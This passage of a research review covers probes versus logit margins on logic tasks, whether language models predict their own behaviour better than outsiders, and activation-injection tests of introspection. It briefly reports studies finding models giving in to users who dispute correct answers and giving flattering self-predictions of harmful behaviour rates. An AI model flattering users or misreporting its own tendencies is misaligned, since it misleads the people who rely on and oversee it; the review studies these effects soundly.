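There are 25 ways to pair a valid conclusion with an invalid one, and the valid one has the higher margin in 22 of them, which gives an AUC of 0.88. But the model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. All ten margins are above zero, so it answers YES every time and is right five times out of ten. The margins have an average of 2.95 and a standard deviation (σ) of 0.64, so the average is 4.6σ above the threshold. Villuri and colleagues measured the same offset in the real data.

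With the threshold at 2.93 instead of zero, the model answers YES to four of the five valid conclusions and one of the five invalid ones, so its accuracy is 80%. The AUC is still 0.88 because moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the margins.

For the real model, Villuri and colleagues fitted the threshold on some logical structures and tested it on others, as they had done for the probe. The fitted value was about 2.93 in every round, and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and requires no labelled conclusions, but it requires knowing that half of the conclusions are valid.

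The fitted value is specific to the prompt it was fitted on. On differently worded prompts, it gave 77% to 83% accuracy where the offsets were similar and 63% to 75% where they differed by about 2σ. The researchers also tried to estimate the value by replacing the content of the question with placeholders, a standard way to measure a model's preference for one answer, but this raised accuracy only to 55.9%.

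To see whether the offset explains the behaviour of more than one model, the researchers varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options for five models from three families. In the 90 combinations where the answer words had their ordinary meaning, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. When the offset exceeded about 2σ, the answers were no better than guesses. The ranking of the conclusions changed much less than the accuracy did.

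Moving the threshold can't fix every bad answer, however, because it can't reverse a ranking. When the prompt asked for "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it did not, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options, meaning that it ranked nearly every invalid conclusion above the valid ones. The token scores still contained the information, but with the wrong sign.

### Why four examples have the same effect

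Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy to 81.4%, almost the same as with the fitted threshold. To check whether the examples had taught the model the task, Villuri and colleagues compared its margins for the same conclusions with and without them.

| | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the margin | 0.880 | 0.893 |
| Average offset | +4.64σ | +0.01σ |
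| Share of margins above zero | 100% | 52.2% |

The examples shifted the margins until about half were negative, and the model began to answer NO. They hardly improved its ability to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. The effect was mainly a shift, but the examples also reordered some conclusions, since the margins with and without them had a rank correlation of 0.79.

This also qualifies the complaint about unequal supervision. The model needed very few labels to close most of the gap, because it mainly lacked a suitable threshold between YES and NO. Letting it reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised its accuracy further, to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8%. No threshold on the original margins could reach that accuracy, so the reasoning probably added new computation.

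### What remains at 4 and 8 billion parameters

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC, margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC, probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

By 4 billion parameters, the model's threshold is about right, and fitting a new one makes almost no difference. When the 8-billion-parameter model answers freely, 113 of its 1,200 answers contain neither YES nor NO, and 93.7% of the rest are correct. Its accuracy seems to drop only because those 113 are counted as errors. Comparing that lower accuracy with a probe's would show a gap that has nothing to do with logic.

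The probe's lead over the margin shrinks from 0.076 in AUC to 0.010 and then 0.008, and the last two figures are only just distinguishable from zero. Still, the probe was right on 52 of the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong. Since the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, it must also have been wrong on about 30 that the model got right.

Some of the probe's success came from the conclusions alone. With the premises removed from the input, a probe on the 0.6B model had an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with them included. Negating a sentence often makes it implausible in any context. For invalid conclusions made by swapping who did what to whom, which leaves the words unchanged, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The model therefore encoded something about the logic, but the headline figure of 0.96 overstates how much. A probe on another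 model's hidden states reached 0.990 on the same conclusions, so the verdict isn't specific to this model.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, comparing the probe with the logit margin helps explain why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases.

| Case | Margin | Probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | Move the threshold |
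| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks well | Use the hidden states |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | None at the readout |

The logic test is mostly a case of miscalibration, with a small concealed part. "Absent" means only that a linear probe found no verdict.

A second task tests whether the method produces gaps where none exist. An ant starts at the origin and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up, and the model must judge whether a stated final position is correct. Every wrong position is the right answer to a different problem, so the position alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct. A probe given only the stated position had an AUC of exactly 0.500.

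Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. With four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's 0.581, so there was almost nothing to recover. With two or three moves, the figures were 0.587 and 0.704.

The results on short mazes complicate the main conclusion. The margin is only slightly better than chance on them, and the probe's lead of 0.118 is larger than on the logic problems. Most of the information the probe recovered was missing from the token scores, so correcting the threshold would have helped little. The share of a gap that comes from miscalibration depends on the task, even for the same model.

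The models in these tests have at most 8 billion parameters, and both tasks are synthetic and in English. Stronger models might give different results, as might natural questions with less certain labels. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, when simply prompted, recognise rhetorical analogies about as well as probes on smaller open models do.

### When the model writes its own answer

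Villuri and colleagues began with a more common kind of test, in which the model writes a conclusion and a probe predicts whether it is correct. They could not show with this test that the probe recovered anything hidden, because a classifier using ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness, had an AUC of 0.870 on new structures, compared with 0.856 for the probe.

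Those labels came from a keyword match, which depends partly on how an answer looks. When two stronger language models judged the answers instead, the share marked correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. With those judgments, the visible features scored 0.947 for the 4-billion-parameter model under the strict standard, while the probe scored 0.818. Even before the model began writing, four simple measures of the problem's difficulty predicted success better than any probe.

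This result arose because these small models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which any reader can spot. A model whose wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones would leave fewer such clues, so the result doesn't overturn earlier findings on short factual answers. But it does mean that researchers studying written answers need a comparison with the visible text before they can claim to have found hidden knowledge.

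### Separate directions for the right answer and the chosen one

Park and colleagues give a different account of the gap. They trained two linear probes on the hidden state just before a model answers a multiple-choice question. A knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and a prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose. The table shows how much more accurate the knowledge probe was than the model.

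| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Probe's lead | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science exams (ARC-Challenge) | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | +0.2 |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 47.8% | +2.5 | 32.6% | +4.1 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 58.8% | +21.3 | 56.7% | +19.6 |
| Age stereotypes (BBQ) | 83.2% | +9.3 | 59.9% | +29.3 |

Each probe has one weight vector per option, and together these vectors span a small subspace of the hidden state. In the middle layers, the average angle between the knowledge and prediction subspaces was 60° to 80°. In later layers it rose to nearly 90°, about the same as between random subspaces. Across eight benchmarks, the knowledge probe and the model tended to disagree more when the angle was larger. The rank correlation was 0.98 for Llama but only 0.62 for Qwen, and with so few benchmarks the Qwen result could be due to chance.

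Park and colleagues then adjusted the hidden states so that the prediction probe's scores matched the knowledge probe's:

h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(k − p)

Here W holds the prediction probe's weights, p holds its scores, and k holds the knowledge probe's scores, which were multiplied by 10 or 30 in the experiments. The formula makes the smallest change to h that produces the desired scores. On TruthfulQA, Llama's accuracy rose from 56.7% to as much as 73.5%, and Qwen's rose from 58.8% to 64.1%. When Qwen wrote its own answers without seeing any options, the gain was 2.5 points.

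The intervention shows that the prediction subspace influences the answer. It doesn't show that the model can access the knowledge probe's output on its own, because the researchers computed that output and inserted it. The angles are also weaker evidence of concealment than they seem. In the logic test, the direction that determines YES or NO was 75° to 79° away from the line between the average valid and invalid states, but at 4 billion parameters it separated valid from invalid states as well as the best probe direction did. Subspaces can be almost perpendicular and still give similar readings, and Park and colleagues found that readings from their two subspaces were partly correlated.

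Miscalibration could also explain part of their gaps. They chose the most balanced of 32 prompt formats and varied the order of the options, which reduces any preference for a particular letter or position but would not remove a preference for a kind of answer. About half of the BBQ questions lack enough information, so the correct option is "undetermined". Llama chose that option in 13% to 27% of cases and the knowledge probe in 38% to 51%. The probe could have learned from thousands of labelled examples that "undetermined" is often right. On TruthfulQA, it could have learned cues like those that Namjoo and colleagues found, although their 68.9% is for judging single answers, not choosing among four.

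Park and colleagues did not compare their probes with a text-only classifier or with corrected option scores, so the size of the concealed part is unknown. Their arithmetic result also depends on the answer format. When Qwen had to answer at once, it chose the right option 47.8% of the time, and the probe was right 50.3% of the time. When Qwen could write out its answer, it was right 91.6% of the time.

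### Baselines for a fair comparison

A gap is easier to interpret when the probe competes with methods that have the same labels but less access to the model. Several such baselines are cheap to run:

- Labelled examples in the prompt. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) tests prompts with 1 to 32 of them.
- The logit margin, scored by AUC and again as an answer after fitting a threshold on the probe's training labels. If the margin does as well as the probe, users need token scores but not hidden states.
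- A classifier trained on the text alone, tested partly on items whose wording points to the wrong label, like the misleading requests in *Structured but Silent*.
- Simple rules. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a rule based on length scored 0.446 at finding where a chain of reasoning went wrong, and a trained probe scored 0.429.

The conclusion can depend on the choice of baseline. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) uses a probe to predict when a model will fall for a misleading shortcut in physics problems. The probe's AUC was 0.76, well above the 0.60 of a classifier that used the model's written reasoning. But a predictor fitted to the uncertainty in the model's outputs reached 0.73, and the difference between it and the probe was too small to rule out chance.

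Researchers can also combine all the outside information and measure how much the hidden states add. The gain varies by attribute, even within one study. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions by at most about 3 points over prompt features when the target was whether an answer would be correct, but by 7.4 points when it was whether the model would decline to answer or make something up. The larger improvement was several times the variation between test runs.

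## Does a model know more about itself than an outsider does?

A model that correctly predicts its own behaviour may only be describing how AI assistants usually behave. An assistant that predicts it will refuse a request for bomb-making instructions will nearly always be right, but anyone who has used a few assistants could make the same prediction. Accurate self-prediction is evidence of self-knowledge only if the model predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider with the same information can.

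Most tests of this kind have found little or no advantage for the model. The clearest exceptions are tests in which the model predicts small details of its next answer, such as the second character, or whether it will recall a fact correctly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that models can have this advantage on certain tasks under favourable conditions, but that it is neither universal nor reliable.

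### Privileged access

Philosophers use "privileged access" for the special way people know their own minds. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, while others have to infer it from what you do. A language model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that an outsider with the same evidence lacks.

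*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition of introspection that doesn't require a model to know more about itself than an outsider does. Under this definition, a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. In the paper's example, a model writes a sentence about elephants, then judges from the sentence whether its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses tokens, was high or low.

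In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that this definition is too easy to meet. Someone who reads a thermometer can correctly report their own fever without introspecting. Song and colleagues require the model's method to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with the weights and unlimited computing power could run a copy of the model.

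They then repeated the temperature test with four GPT and Gemini models. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature when it asked for a factual one. The models judged their own sentences no better than other models' sentences, and did no better than guessing on either. Temperature is unlikely to reveal privileged access, though, because the software applies it after the network has computed its token scores. The hidden states therefore reflect it only through the tokens already chosen.

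The usual test subtracts one score from another:

self-advantage = accuracy of A's predictions about A − accuracy of B's predictions about A

B is the outsider and needs the same evidence about A. If B is a weaker model, A may do better through general ability, so researchers usually run the test in both directions.

The outsider can also be a simple classifier. In some experiments, researchers derive labels from a model's hidden states and show the model examples of inputs with their labels. If the model then labels new inputs correctly, it appears to know its own states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) gave the same task to classifiers that saw only the numbers representing the input before any layer had processed them. The classifiers matched or beat Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the researchers used labels that no longer followed the meaning of the text, the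 model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. Activation injection avoids this problem because the input text contains no clue about the injected vector.

### Training a model to predict itself

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reported the first positive result from a comparison with an outsider. They asked models to predict some property of how they would answer a question, such as the answer's second character. They then compared each prediction with what the model wrote when asked the question directly.

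Each model was fine-tuned on examples of its own behaviour, and a second model was then fine-tuned on the same examples, so the second model had the same evidence about the first model's behaviour. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the first model's behaviour on new questions.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
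| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model had a 13 to 17 point advantage in predicting itself. Since the advantage appears in both rows, a difference in general ability can't explain it. In another test, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model again to change its behaviour. Its predictions about itself shifted towards the new behaviour, which would not happen if it had only memorised facts about its old behaviour.

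The proposed explanation is self-simulation, in which the model computes part of the answer it would give while it processes the hypothetical question, then derives the requested property from that partial answer. This would also explain why the method failed for several properties, where the models did no better than always guessing the most common behaviour. These properties tended to involve long answers, which a model probably can't simulate before it starts writing.

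The models also had no advantage in predicting whether hints or follow-up questions would sway them. The training did not clearly improve their scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances.

### The problem of similar models

Similar models tend to give similar answers. Even without privileged access to itself, Llama may therefore predict its own answers better than GPT-4o does, because GPT-4o is a less similar model. A stricter test would use an outsider that is almost identical to the model.

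Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, ran such a test on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some differed from each other only in the random numbers used to start training. Using Hu and Levy's measurements, they compared a model's direct preference, which is the sentence in a pair that it gives the higher probability, with its stated preference, which is the one it picks when asked for the better English sentence. They expressed both as differences in log probability and averaged the stated preference over both orders of the sentences. If model A has privileged access, its stated preferences should follow its own direct preferences more closely than those of a nearly identical model B.

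On 294 pairs of sentences on which the models disagreed, a model's stated preferences correlated more strongly with another model's direct preferences when the two models were more alike, but they did not correlate with its own direct preferences any more strongly than similarity would predict. With similarity held constant, the correlation within a model was slightly lower than the correlation between unrelated models. The same pattern appeared when the models had to choose the more likely next word, even in random strings of words that have no correct continuation.

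This result weakens the case for privileged access, but it doesn't refute the earlier finding. The 21 models had no training in self-prediction, which Binder and colleagues had found necessary for good results. Stated and direct preferences also correlated at no more than 0.25, even within one model, so there was little agreement in which a self-advantage could show up.

Later studies that trained models to describe themselves have had mixed results. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained several models to describe what directions in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B represent. Each model received the direction itself as part of its input. Another language model scored the descriptions out of 100.

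| Model giving the description | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the model described) | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after learning to translate the smaller model's hidden states | 74.1 |

The model described itself better than Qwen and the larger Llama did, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. But the two closely related models described it as well as it described itself, and learning to translate the hidden states closed most of the gap for the 70B model. The advantage therefore seems to come from using the same internal format, which closely related models share.

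Two studies from August 2026 trained models to answer questions about their own behaviour and found no consistent advantage over outsiders. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each learned to predict its own behaviour and the other's, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) used reinforcement learning to improve self-predictions in three model families, but tests across models found no consistent evidence that the improvement came from privileged access.

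Models can predict their own behavior poorly. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that a short misleading statement would not change their answer to a grade-school math problem. The statement changed GPT-5.5's answer in 9 of 10 attempts and Gemini's in all 10.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its own behaviour helped other models predict that behaviour more than a different model's explanation did, even when the different model was stronger. Access to its own written reasoning may account for part of this advantage, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not reason before answering, also showed it. The competing explanations came from other model families, so similarity could explain this result too. When *The Quine Test* (2026) gave a model and an observer the same information and prompt, the model's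 descriptions of itself were no better or worse than the observer's.

### What models say about their general tendencies

Developers often want to know how frequently a model will give in to pressure, misuse a tool or lie. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models can predict such rates, using nine behavioural evaluations and twelve entries from six developers. The entries were six small to medium models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), with each frontier model entered once with reasoning and once without.

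In the sycophancy test, for example, a model answers exam questions in many subjects and a user then disputes its correct answers. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often the model gave in for each subject, asked it to predict those rates, and correlated the two. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject, so its predictions couldn't be used to tell which subjects were riskier. When it was shown the exact questions, the correlation was 0.20. The average rate at which the other models gave in, which can be calculated without asking Llama anything, had a correlation of 0.37 with Llama's behaviour.

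The next table gives averages over all models and evaluations.

| Information provided | Model asked about itself | Outside comparison | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | Same question about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| Model's record in other parts of the evaluation | +0.19 | Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record | +0.28 |
| Exact test items | +0.24 | Same question about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
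| Exact test items | +0.24 | Average of other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking about the model itself rather than about AI agents in general did not. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be chance. Averaging several models' answers cancels some of their errors, so the +0.35 is less striking than it looks. A fairer comparison scores each model's answers against its own behaviour and against other models' behaviour, which gave correlations of +0.27 and +0.25 respectively.

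A model can only have self-knowledge about behaviour that distinguishes it from other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of such behaviour as

1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation measurement noise allows. For example, if r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 0.56. For exam performance, the share was only about 0.04, because the models did poorly on the same subjects. A model that fails to beat outsiders on exam performance may therefore have had nothing distinctive to report.

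The share reached about 0.97 in evaluations of agents that have to follow a company's policies, where a model had far more to know about itself. But the self-predictions in these evaluations were also based on the least information. Even in the condition with exact items, the model saw only the start of each task, so it may have failed because long interactions are hard to predict.

Models may still have some self-knowledge that the averages don't show. After Blandfort and Pawar removed everything that the other models' behaviour could predict, self-predictions based on the exact items still correlated with the model's behaviour at +0.12. They caution that a model could achieve this by reading the items well, without any self-knowledge. Frontier models' self-reports were not significantly more accurate than those of smaller models, although the uncertainty was too large to rule out a modest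 improvement.

The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers became more flattering. On six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general when they had only a description, and 0.09 lower when they saw the items. They also predicted higher exam scores for themselves, so they were not simply favouring low numbers. A developer who wants to forecast harmful behaviour would therefore do better to ask about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main comparisons.

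They also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed that behaviour. Suppose a model gives in to users 30% of the time and learns to report 30%. If the training lowers its actual rate to 20%, the 30% report is out of date. The improvement in prediction did not generally carry over to other evaluations, and training on single prompts did not help the models predict their overall rates.

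### Evidence from models without special training

*Me, Myself, and π* reports that models can predict themselves better than other models can, without any fine-tuning for the purpose. Besides the prediction of single words, its benchmark has three tasks:

- The model predicts which option it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning, but has to answer without reasoning.
- The model sees one of its own responses and identifies which of five similar questions produced it.
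- The model writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the same model guesses the word.

Across the tasks, models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). This is evidence for self-knowledge because the researchers chose tasks on which different models give different answers. General knowledge of how AI assistants behave would be less useful on these tasks than in predicting sycophancy.

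Like *Looking Inward*, however, this comparison does not control for similarity between models. In the game of clues, a model and its copy have the same associations between words, so the copy can guess well without access to the first model's internal states. Nearly all the models also scored above 90% in the game, which leaves little room for differences between them.

The result on ethical dilemmas is more interesting. The researchers measured how far GPT-5.2's choices after reasoning differed from two kinds of quick answer. One was its immediate choice, and the other was its prediction of what it would choose after reasoning. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence

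KL = Σ p log(p / q)

where p is the probability of each option after reasoning and q is its probability in the quick answer. The prediction was much closer than the immediate choice, so the model's forecast did more than repeat its first reaction.

The researchers conclude that the model has latent access to its long-term behaviour. But this measure penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a prompt that only made the model less certain could also improve the score. This part of the test also didn't compare the model with an outsider, and another model might have forecast GPT-5.2's choices equally well.

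### Comparing a model's own hidden states with another model's

Probes allow a similar test without asking the model about itself. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. One probe used the model's own hidden states at the end of the question, before any answer. Others learned to predict the same labels from the hidden states of a different model that had read the same question.

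Both kinds of probe can use public information, such as how obscure the topic is. Only a probe on the model's own hidden states could also use private information, such as whether the model has recalled the fact. If that probe does better, the difference is evidence of private information.

Ashuach and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Over all the questions, a probe on a model's own hidden states had no reliable advantage over a probe on another model's. Gemma's own probe was slightly ahead on factual questions, but Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so they may just represent the questions better.

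The researchers suspected that agreement between models was hiding the private information. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions. Suppose Llama and Qwen agree in this way on 800 of 1,000 questions, and a probe detects perfectly whether Llama will be right. Although the probe contains no information about Qwen, it will also be right about Qwen on those 800 questions and wrong on the other 200.

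They therefore scored the probes only on questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. They still trained the probes on all questions, because a probe trained only on disagreements could learn to reverse the other model's signal. The table shows the range of differences in AUC between a model's own probe and the best outside probe, averaged over layers.

| | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
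|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, all questions | +0.017 to +0.021 | −0.012 to +0.002 | −0.010 to −0.005 |
| Facts, disagreements | +0.023 to +0.034 | +0.018 to +0.032 | +0.015 to +0.016 |
| Mathematics, all questions | −0.025 to −0.006 | −0.014 to −0.005 | −0.011 to 0.000 |
| Mathematics, disagreements | −0.035 to −0.010 | −0.011 to +0.012 | −0.060 to −0.004 |

On factual questions that divided the models, each model's own probe did better on all three datasets, and all nine differences were statistically significant. The probes had no such advantage in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that models differ in which facts they can recall, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem. The factual advantage was absent in the early layers and grew with depth, which supports the idea that it depends on recalling facts.

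The advantage is small, though. The paper's figure of about 5% is a share of the distance to a perfect AUC, and the AUC itself rose by only 0.015 to 0.034. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the reported figures imply an AUC of about 0.50 for the best outside probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own. The advantage was larger at the best layers, up to 0.08.

Keeping only the questions where the models disagree also lowers the outside probes' scores. If a probe on Llama's hidden states has learned to detect Llama's own success, that signal favors the wrong prediction about Qwen on every such question. The gap still indicates that the hidden states contain something specific to each model, since purely public information would help both probes equally. But it overstates how much a model's own hidden states would help on ordinary questions. The models' own probes also beat a probe on an embedding model, which answers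 no questions and so should avoid most of this penalty.

### Tracing a report to its cause

Comparing a model with an outsider can't show how the model arrives at its report. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside the network for what causes the report. They call a self-report faithful if it matches the model's behaviour, and grounded if it arises from the process that produces that behaviour. A report can be faithful without being grounded, for example when a model correctly guesses its behaviour from common sense.

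To rule out common sense, they invented preferences at random. They used LoRA to train Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine. Each character had a weight pᵢ for each of five attributes, including noise and price, and the model learned to choose the option with the higher value of

U = Σ pᵢ (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where xᵢ is the option's value for attribute i, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of that attribute's range. The training examples contained only choices and never mentioned the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute.

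| Training step | Correlation of choices with the true weights | Correlation of reports with the choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could report its weights, and its reports later became accurate without any training in reporting. Removing the LoRA changes layer by layer showed that the later version relied on preferences stored five or six layers earlier in the network. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this earlier position let the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words use the preferences.

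They then trained 32 pairs of adapters (sets of LoRA matrices), each pair on the same character and data. One adapter in each pair produced faithful reports and the other did not. For each adapter, they estimated how much every component contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two sets of contributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in the faithful adapters and 0.08 in the others. The faithful adapters used more of the same components for both tasks, which is evidence that their reports were grounded.

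The two groups overlapped, so the measure can't be used to tell whether a particular report is grounded. It also may not work for preferences more complicated than five weights. A report can be grounded without privileged access, since an observer who sees enough choices can work out the weights, as Atkinson and colleagues did by fitting a regression to 16 choices per character.

### How the positive and negative results can both hold

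Differences in the kind of behaviour being predicted explain much of the disagreement. Binder and colleagues propose that a model processing a hypothetical question can compute the start of its answer on the spot. But Blandfort and Pawar point out that no single run of the network represents how often the model gives in to users across dozens of subjects, so there may be no such rate for the model to read off. On this view, fine-tuning can connect a model's report to its next answer, but can teach the model its general tendencies only as facts to memorise.

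The results also depend on who the outsider is. Llama can be better than GPT-4o at predicting Llama, but no better than a near-twin. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey accepts that models are better at predicting themselves and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned abstractions. Lindsey adds that this doesn't show they are aware of their own processing. Singh and colleagues similarly note that a model could predict its answer by simulating it, which would involve privileged access but no representation of its own states as such.

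Finally, studies of self-reports and studies of probes measure different things. A model's hidden states can contain private information about whether it will recall a fact, even if the model never uses that information when it describes itself. So the small advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found is compatible with self-reports that are no better than an outsider's predictions. None of these studies compared self-reports and probes on the same questions. A study could do this by taking questions on which two models disagree, asking each model how likely it and the other are to be right, and running the four corresponding probes. If only the probes showed an advantage for the model's own hidden states, that would be evidence that the model encodes self-knowledge it does not report.

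## Can a model report the current state of its own activations?

Researchers usually can't check a model's report about its internal state because they don't know the true answer. With activation injection, they know the answer because they changed the activations themselves. They can ask the model whether anything has changed, where the change is, or what it is about.

Some models answer questions about their current activations correctly far more often than chance, while others deny a change to their activations that a probe detects almost every time. The same model can do either, depending on which layer the experimenter alters and how the question is worded.

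### Setting the true answer by hand

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, write the change to each altered token as

h ← h + α r v

where v is a direction of length 1, r is the typical length of a hidden state at that layer, and α is the strength. At α = 1 the added vector is as long as an ordinary hidden state, and at α = 4 it is four times as long. The direction can be random or can stand for a concept. To get a vector for "dust", for example, a researcher records the hidden state after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracts the average for other words.

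A correct answer doesn't prove that the model detected the injection, so careful studies include controls for several shortcuts.

| Shortcut | Control |
|---|---|
| The model says yes every time | Sham trials with no injection |
| The injection pushes all answers towards yes | Unrelated questions whose correct answer is no |
| The model reacts to any disruption | Random vectors that disrupt the output equally |
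| The model's earlier words give the change away | A copy of the model that sees only the text |

### Naming an injected concept

Lindsey introduced this kind of test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in October 2025 alongside Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models*. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, identified the injected concept, and reported an injection before mentioning the concept.

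The order matters because a model can also notice an injection by reading its own output. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. Lindsey did not count such cases.

Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer (about two thirds of the way through the model) and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported one. Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions. Opus 4.1 noticed random vectors in 9 of 100 trials, and only when they were larger than the concept vectors that worked best.

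The model failed most trials. It often missed weak injections, while strong ones dominated its answers or made them nonsensical. Sometimes the injected concept affected the answer, but the model didn't report it. After an injection of "ocean", Opus 4.1 wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Lindsey sets four criteria for what the paper calls introspective awareness:

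- Accuracy: the description of the internal state is correct.
- Grounding: a different internal state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: the model did not infer the state from its own output.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state, and doesn't just put the state into words.

The last criterion is the hardest to test. Injecting "love" could make a model complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love" without recognizing the thought. Lindsey therefore asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, because a tendency to say "love" does not by itself produce a yes. Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence and did not look for the representation itself.

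Models can also detect an injection without being able to name it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found this in large open models, which tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) repeated the test with models that accept images as well as text. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of concept injections and 9% of random ones, and never reported one when nothing was injected. But it named the right concept in only 3.3% of trials, less often than when it was prompted for the first word that came to mind.

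### Detection that does not reach the answer

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct while it processed a first exchange, then removed the injection before asking the model about it. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token, and attention draws on them later. The researchers fixed the wording of the first exchange in advance, so any evidence of the injection had to come from these stored results.

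They had the answer begin with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word was "yes".

| Prompt | No injection | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that researchers can inject concepts | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Adds a document on how models could detect this | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The document explained how earlier hidden states can influence later ones and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability of a "yes" answer rose sharply when there was an injection but barely rose when there wasn't.

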